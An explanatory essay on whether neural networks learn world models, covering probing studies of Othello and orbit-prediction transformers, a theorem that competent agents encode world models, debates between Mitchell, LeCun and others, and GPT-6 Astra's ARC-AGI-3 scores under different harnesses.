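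A network can contain the state without generalising by means of it. Suppose a network's internal vector is (s, 10h), where s is +1 or −1 and gives the state, and h is +1 or −1 and gives some detail of the history. A probe fitted to enough varied examples can read s perfectly from the first coordinate. Now fine-tune on just two examples, (1, 10) with label +1 and (−1, −10) with label −1. The smallest weights that fit both are

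(1, 10) / 101.

For a new input with s = 1 and h = −1, the vector is (1, −10), and the prediction is (1 − 100) / 101 = −0.98. The network represents the state correctly, but its prediction follows the history because the history is the larger component of the vector. The share of variance that an attribute explains can therefore affect how a network generalises, even when a probe reads the attribute perfectly.

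### Othello under the new test

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on Othello games. Each network's top predicted move was legal more than 99% of the time. The table compares three of them with untrained networks fine-tuned in the same way.

| Network | R, untrained | R, trained on games | D, untrained | D, trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
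| Recurrent network | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Training on games made all three networks worse at telling different boards apart. It also made two of them treat identical boards more alike, but not the transformer.

This result is compatible with the experiments in which changing a represented disc changed an Othello network's predicted moves. Those experiments tested how a network does the task it was trained on, while Vafa and colleagues tested how it learns a new one.

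The new tasks use random labels, so two boards that differ by a single disc are as likely to have different labels as the same one. A network that represents each square separately tends to give such boards similar predictions, which lowers D even if the network represents the board perfectly. A low R is better evidence that the network relied on something besides the board. The test sequences had at most ten moves, so the scores cover only the opening of the game.

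Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves, which is all that training on games required. The transformer's D was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. That fits their explanation, but boards with the same legal moves may also be similar in other ways.

Training on games helped the transformer learn new labels that depended on the board in a simple way. Its accuracy at telling which colour had more discs was 75.4% without that training and 95.6% with it.

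Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks with better probe scores also do better on such tasks. They combine each network's two scores into the ratio R / (1 − D) and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on three tasks, but they omit the signs. All three correlations are negative when recalculated from their tables for all ten trained and untrained networks. The untrained recurrent network has by far the highest ratio, at about 0.228 / 0.010 = 22.8, and the lowest accuracy on two of the tasks. The tables therefore do not support using this ratio to predict how well a network will learn new tasks.

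### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict numbers calculated from the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and compared it with an "oracle" model that was given those quantities directly. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

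They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, and r is the distance between them. The researchers took five samples of the fine-tuned model's predictions and used a search program to find a simple formula for each. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. For the oracle's predictions, it found the correct law every time.

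The five formulas don't necessarily mean that the transformer applied five different laws. If its predictions follow no simple formula, the search program will fit whatever pattern happens to appear in each sample. There is stronger evidence that the transformer didn't apply one general law than that it applied several local ones.

A planet's mass, m₁, also has almost no effect on its orbit, because it cancels when we divide the force by m₁ to get the acceleration. A network trained on orbits therefore can't work out the size of the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also tried two-body systems with similar masses, and the model still failed to recover Newton's law.

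In a small additional test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received an orbit and ten force values in the prompt and had to fill in the remaining force values. Most results were poor. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model might have failed to apply Newton's law even if it had learned it.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed partly because of how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones. In the trained model, a linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four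 blurred clouds. The model still predicted orbits very accurately, so its later layers must have made good use of these vectors.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the earlier positions so that the networks would learn to cope with their own small errors. The results depended on how many past positions a network could use.

| Positions available | Probe for force, R² | Probe for the shape of the ellipse, R² |
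|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a network can work out the ellipse and continue along it, much as Kepler described orbits. With two, it has to predict the next step from the planet's current motion. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms come straight from the input, so the network has to supply the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately but encoded force less well, so a more accurate predictor is not necessarily closer to Newton's law.

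This approach works partly because every orbit in the new experiment had the same central mass, whereas the star's mass varied in Vafa's data. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star attracts it. A network would need at least a third position to work that out.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether the network would use its representation of force to learn a new task. Running Vafa's fine-tuning test on the two-position network would show whether a better representation of force also leads to better generalisation.

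## What this evidence says about general intelligence

The network that encodes gravitational force almost perfectly from two past positions can only continue an orbit. Yet people often cite such representations in arguments about general intelligence. The testing organisation ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A representation of age, depth or force is not such an ability, so any argument from these representations to AGI needs further premises.

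### The charge of mere statistics

One argument uses structured codes to answer a criticism:

1. A system that only reproduces the surface statistics of its training data cannot be generally intelligent.
2. Critics say that neural networks are systems of this kind.
3. Some networks have structured codes for people, objects or places and use them to compute their output.
4. Those networks therefore do more than reproduce surface statistics, and the criticism does not apply to them.

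Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made a similar argument in 2023. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) quotes him as saying that the Othello network is a compelling demonstration that language models "figure out what the world really is like rather than blindly parrot words". OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever makes a broader claim, quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025), that text is a projection of the world and that a network trained to predict it learns a compressed, usable representation of people and their circumstances. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

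The third premise is best supported for the Othello network, because changing a disc in the network's internal representation of the board changes the moves it predicts in the way the rules require. That one case refutes the claim that no network does more than reproduce surface statistics, though it leaves open whether a particular chat model does. The evidence from months and places supports the premise less well. Word counts alone are enough to arrange months in a circle and places in a rough map, so finding either arrangement in a network doesn't show that the network went beyond surface statistics.

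Structured representations are not sufficient for general intelligence, so even if all the premises hold, the argument only removes an objection to calling a network generally intelligent. The face generators of 2015 to 2020 had directions for gender and age but could only draw faces. The Othello network comes closest to meeting the strict 2025 criteria for a world model, and it can only predict legal moves.

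Someone might still treat structured codes as evidence that falls short of proof. How much they count for depends on how often systems without general intelligence have them too. Suppose that 95% of generally intelligent systems would have such codes, that 90% of other trained networks have them, and that we initially give a system a 20% chance of being generally intelligent. Finding the codes raises this to

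0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.21.

Finding no codes for age or position would lower the estimate to 0.11. The figures are invented, but researchers have found such codes in nearly every kind of network they have examined, so their presence can't change the estimate much.

### Competent agents and the models they encode

The other argument is that general competence requires a world model. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives before acting. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had rejected the idea for robots, arguing that "the world is its own best model." A robot has less need to remember a room if it can look at it again. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes both positions.

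Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned the question into a theorem. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. When it takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal,

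P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds),

where δ is its failure rate relative to the best agent. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who sees only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate every P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

They call this set of estimated probabilities a world model.

In the proof, the agent faces choices that depend on the probability in question. For example, a robot might face a door that opens on 70% of pushes. Before pushing it ten times, the robot must press one of two buttons to bet on whether the door will open at most r times or more than r times. The door opens at most six times with a probability of 0.35 and at most seven times with a probability of 0.62, so an optimal robot bets on "more than r" up to r = 6 and on "at most r" from r = 7. From that switch alone, an observer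 can work out that the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. The range is narrower with more pushes and wider if the robot sometimes bets badly.

The bound also shows how much an agent can leave out. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.7, the error is at most 0.15 for goals of 21 sub-goals and 0.02 for goals of 1,001. But if an event has a probability of 0.001, an agent that handles 101 sub-goals can be wrong by almost 0.005, nearly five times that probability, so it need not know whether the event ever happens. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that pursues only goals its next action achieves or misses.

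They also tested the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and agents that act partly at random. Partly random agents must perform better than the original theorem required, with δ below one half. The extended theorem also requires competence on far fewer goals, each a choice between only two sequences.

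### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns what an agent does, so it applies however the agent computes its choices. An enormous table that lists the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, since an observer could recover the door's probability from its entries. Yet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition excludes such a table, because nothing inside it represents a state. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. So Brooks could accept the theorem and still deny that his robots use an internal model.

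In another respect, the theorem's world model includes more than the representations that probes find. It specifies what each action leads to, whereas a probe for position or for a game board reads only the present state. An agent could represent every object in a room and still be unable to predict what happens when it pushes one of them. The depth map in Stable Diffusion and the gender direction in a face generator are therefore at most small parts of a world model in this sense.

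The theorem's assumptions also often don't hold in ordinary life. An agent that breaks a vase can't return to a state where the vase is whole, and few environments keep the same probabilities forever. Richens and colleagues expect that more realistic conditions would only make general competence harder to achieve.

The theorem implies that a competent agent already encodes a world model. It gives no reason to expect that adding a model makes an agent competent, though people sometimes read it that way. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a project from June 2026, cites it as proof that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, and then sets out to train a language model that simulates an agent's environment (*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026)). That may well be useful, but choosing good actions also takes planning. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess has a perfect model of what every move leads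 to but still plays badly.

### Hidden variables and many tasks

The theorem does not explain why a network should learn separate codes for properties such as age and position. A network can fit its data equally well with codes that mix them, as Locatello and colleagues proved for unlabelled pictures. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) shows that a preference for simple solutions can lead a network to learn separate codes, provided that it learns many tasks at once.

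Zhang and colleagues suppose that d hidden variables, each +1 or −1, determine each input and can be recovered from it. A task is any function of the input. The network can solve each task directly, or it can first compute a shared code and use it to solve all the tasks. Any function of such variables can be written as a weighted sum of products of them, and its *degree* is the number of variables in the largest product in the sum. For example, 3z₁ + 2z₂ has degree 1 and z₁z₂ has degree 2. Zhang and colleagues assume that training finds the solution with the lowest total degree.

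For a single task, the direct solution is never more complex than one that goes through a shared code. With many tasks, the network pays for the code only once, and it can save a little on each task. Which code wins depends on the tasks. Take two hidden variables, z₁ for a person's gender and z₂ for age. One possible code is (z₁, z₂), and another is (w₁, w₂) = (z₁, z₁z₂), which holds the same information because z₂ = w₁w₂. A task such as 3z₁ + 2z₂ has degree 1 in the first code. In the second it becomes 3w₁ + 2w₁w₂, which has degree 2. Typical tasks of degree 2 have degree 2 in both codes. If a tenth of the tasks have degree 1, the average is

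0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9

for the first code and 2.0 for the second. The cost of computing the code itself disappears from the average as the number of tasks grows. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version: with unlimited tasks and any positive share at each degree, the simplest solution recovers the true variables, except that it may reorder them or swap +1 and −1. If tasks are instead a uniform sample of all possible functions, every code that keeps the information costs the same on average, and the true variables have no advantage.

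The alternative codes differ by the same kind of multiplication that converts "black" and "white" into "mine" and "yours" in Othello. With Othello too, the network seems to have learned the version that made its task simple.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that using the recovered variables can help a network generalize beyond its training inputs. If training covers only inputs in which few of the variables are −1, a network that uses the recovered variables makes no errors on the remaining inputs on some tasks, while the simplest direct solution does worse than always answering 0. This holds only for tasks that the hidden variables make much simpler. Predicting the brightness of one pixel, for example, may become harder when the network works from a description of the scene.

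These results make it more plausible that a model trained on varied text or pictures will find real properties of people and objects. But the theorem's conditions are strong. Every combination of the hidden variables has to occur, which isn't true of photographs of people, since toddlers don't have beards. Some tasks must have degree 1, which Zhang and colleagues call a limitation and hope to remove. The network also has to find the simplest solution, and which solution is simplest depends on its architecture. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of a transformer's usual activation functions with the identity or the square. The modified transformers predicted the motion of thrown and colliding objects better than standard ones at speeds and sizes outside the training range, although both fitted the training data equally well. The theorem doesn't require the tasks to involve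 actions, so a network can satisfy its conditions and still lack the kind of world model that Richens and colleagues study.

### How strict the definition has to be

Whether general intelligence requires a world model therefore depends on what counts as one.

| What "world model" means | Example | Does broad competence require it? |
|---|---|---|
| A readable code for the present state | The Othello board | Not proved, since the theorem covers only what an agent does |
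| Probabilities of what each action leads to, recoverable from the agent's choices | The door | Yes, for many multi-step goals under Richens and colleagues' assumptions |
| Knowledge of which of two simultaneous variables affects the other | A thermometer and the room it measures | Not for new goals, but yes for adapting to enough changes in the environment |
| A compressed causal model that the system can run forwards | A simulator of the solar system | Not proved |

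The third row comes from earlier work by Richens and Everitt, which Richens and colleagues compare with their own. A thermometer's reading and the room's temperature normally change together, so an agent can pursue new goals in the room without knowing which depends on which. But if someone holds a match to the thermometer, the agent needs to know that the room hasn't become hotter. An agent that copes with new environments must therefore know more than an agent that only pursues new goals in a familiar environment.

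### Collections of heuristics

Mitchell, who works on AI and cognition, uses a definition close to the last row. She defines a world model as a compressed model that captures causes and that a system can simulate to make predictions. She places candidates on a scale devised by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas and illustrated with models of the solar system. A lookup table contains only stored answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can help predict what would happen if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell compares the codes for places and dates to maps, and a language model's record of who did what in a story to an orrery. In 2025 she knew of little evidence for anything like a simulator.

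The Othello results did not persuade her at first, because the original probes were powerful enough to work out the board themselves. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she writes that the linear probes changed her mind, and that she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the finding. But in 2024 a group of student researchers reported that the same network computes the board with many local rules. One unit roughly follows this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. The rule ignores who owned those squares before, which matters in the actual game. Some of the network's rules contradict each other, and only their combined effect is nearly always right.

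Mitchell concludes that the network may be closer to Ptolemy's epicycles, a collection of heuristics, than to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Such a collection can predict well and still fail in unfamiliar situations, and she suspects that large language models rely on heuristics at a much greater scale. She suggests that people may differ because our memory is small and our surroundings keep changing, so we can't store a rule for every case and have to form abstractions.

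A network that uses many local rules may still have a model of the board. An Othello board has exactly 960 combinations of a playable square, a direction and a number of trapped discs. A list with one exact rule for each combination would update every board correctly. A person would write one general rule and apply it repeatedly, but a network that passes each position through a fixed number of layers has to carry out the repetitions in parallel. Mitchell's stronger argument is that the network's rules are inexact. She also proposes adapting to a 10 × 10 board as a sign of abstraction, but that is not a fair test of this network, which has no tokens for the extra squares.

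Route finding allows a fairer test. Researchers from Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they closed 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. Quanta Magazine takes this to show that the model had a patchwork of guesses about each corner instead of a consistent map, which would have let it find detours. The test resembles a classic one from psychology. In 1948, Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, and he proposed that they had a map in their heads (*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short history). But finding a detour requires both a map and the ability to plan a new route with it. A model with a perfect map would also fail if training had taught it only to continue along ordinary routes.

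The theorem on competent agents by Richens and colleagues doesn't refute Mitchell's heuristics view either, because a collection of heuristics that succeeds at enough long goals also encodes the probabilities, as the enormous table does.

### Text prediction and planning

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has a more basic objection to language models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, he argues that models that produce text one token at a time lack world models in principle, and that a different architecture is necessary. Roughly, his reasoning is that a system has to predict the results of its actions in order to plan, and that learning to predict the next token, however well, doesn't give it that ability. With the philosopher Jacob Browning, LeCun has written that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence".

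The last step of LeCun's argument doesn't follow from the others. A network can learn a representation it wasn't trained to produce, if the representation helps with its task. For example, a network trained to predict Othello moves also learned to track the board. Text also contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, so LeCun has to claim that these descriptions are too sparse or too indirect, which is an empirical question.

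Combined with the theorem, LeCun's view makes a testable prediction. If a system reaches many multi-step goals, its choices encode what its actions lead to. So if language models lack that information, they must fail at long tasks in environments where they can't rely on memorised solutions. Success would count against his general claim about the architecture. It would be weaker evidence about training on language alone, because developers also train current systems on images and reward them for completing tasks.

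In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that language models lack the explicit models that ordinary software contains. A video game, for instance, stores a map, each character's location and what the player is carrying. A programmer can inspect and correct this record much more easily than a pattern of activations.

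### Understanding beyond a world model

Gupta and Pruthi argue that even a good world model would fall short of human understanding. They define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. One of their cases is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. Someone puts 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. The falling dominoes test for divisors, and one particular domino falls only if 641 has a divisor other than 1 and itself. A model that tracks every domino can explain that this domino stays up because its neighbours never fell, and can trace the causes back through other dominoes, but a person would want the explanation that 641 is prime.

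They make a similar point about proofs. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that checking each step of a proof is not enough for most people, who also want to know why the steps come in that order. A system that tracks the logical state after each step can verify the proof without being able to identify its key idea. They also argue, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that someone can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's atom without understanding the theory if they don't know that Bohr wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

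One reply is that a world model could include a state for "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can be a state, no failure of understanding could count against world models, and the explanation lies in the choice of states rather than in the model. This is right about world models in general, but the claim that a particular network represents a particular state is still testable. Researchers can name the state in advance, probe for it, compare the probe with a simple baseline, and change the representation to see whether the output changes. The state "belongs to the player about to move", which is already more abstract than "black", passed such a test.

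Gupta and Pruthi dispute the inference from having a world model to having understanding, but they don't claim that AI systems cannot understand. Their argument applies to general intelligence only if general intelligence requires this kind of understanding. A system that acquired every human skill could explain why the domino stays up, and it is hard to see what more ARC Prize's definition could require of it.

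The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen says in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that genuine understanding also requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT isn't. On this view, someone who says that it is raining normally knows how rain feels. No probe could establish or rule out understanding in this sense, because it depends on how a system is connected to the world. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, treats understanding as a relation between a system and a particular target. We could then say whether a network understands the Othello board without deciding whether it understands anything else.

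### Judging by behaviour

Perhaps we can judge whether a network has general intelligence without looking inside it. In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue from behaviour that language models already do. Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that they use increasingly demanding levels of evidence, as we do with people. The first level is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary science. They say that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, which few humans reach.

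Knowing how a network was trained tells us little about what it learned. Nobody could have deduced from the training task alone that the Othello network would track the board. The evidence on structured codes shows that a network trained to predict may do more than predict, and it is most useful to Chen, Belkin and colleagues in answering the objection that people and language models aren't comparable. That objection rests on the fact that humans are our original example of intelligence, while engineers built language models to predict tokens.

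If general intelligence is an ability to acquire skills, then a system's behaviour determines whether it has that ability, and a probe's results could not overrule the behaviour. But a test covers only some behaviour. The transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted positions almost perfectly but failed when tested on forces, and the Manhattan model gave good directions until streets closed. In both cases, another test of behaviour exposed the failure. Internal evidence can help researchers choose which tests to try, and it might let them predict where a system will fail. Researchers have little such evidence so far for large language models.

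### GPT-6 Astra in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests behaviour in situations meant to be new, using turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, infer the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was tested with two *harnesses*, which are programs that pass information between a model and a game. In the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

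| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

OpenAI declared an AGI era based on a score of 99.9%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The model's weights are the same for the 99.9% and 62.7% scores, so the difference comes from what the system can keep from one request to the next. A probe that reads the activations at a single moment would miss this difference. Each score measures the model together with its harness, and 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing models.

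ARC Prize also counted how many actions Astra needed, which indicates how quickly it learned a game. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median comes from tests with about 500 members of the public and includes only those who completed the level. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calls this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when the systems succeeded.

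Astra's notes are directly relevant to the disagreement about world models. It recorded objects, rules and plans in its own compact shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player is facing. In a third harness that let it run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with guards. One searched for routes, another modelled the moving patrols, and a third compared its predictions with what happened. These programs are close to what Craik described, and they are explicit models that a system can run forwards, the kind Mitchell and Marcus found missing.

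However, the models are written in text and code, so they don't show how the network's activations represent the game. Astra may use heuristics to write good models. That may not matter much for the question of general intelligence, since people also think with pencil and paper. But the people who took this test had neither a scratch pad nor a tool for running code. ARC Prize also describes only selected games and did not test whether Astra's play depends on the notes. An experimenter could test this by changing the recorded position and checking whether Astra's next moves suit the false position, much as researchers changed a disc on the represented Othello board.

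The theorem on competent agents does not yet apply to these results. In a game without chance, P is always 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero, so an agent that could reach every multi-step goal would have to encode the rules exactly. But each ARC-AGI-3 level sets only one goal, which an agent can reach without learning the parts of the game that don't matter for it. Asking Astra to pursue many different goals in a game it has already solved would come closer to the theorem's conditions.

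ARC Prize calls the result a noticeable step change but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite end, whereas ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a person can acquire.
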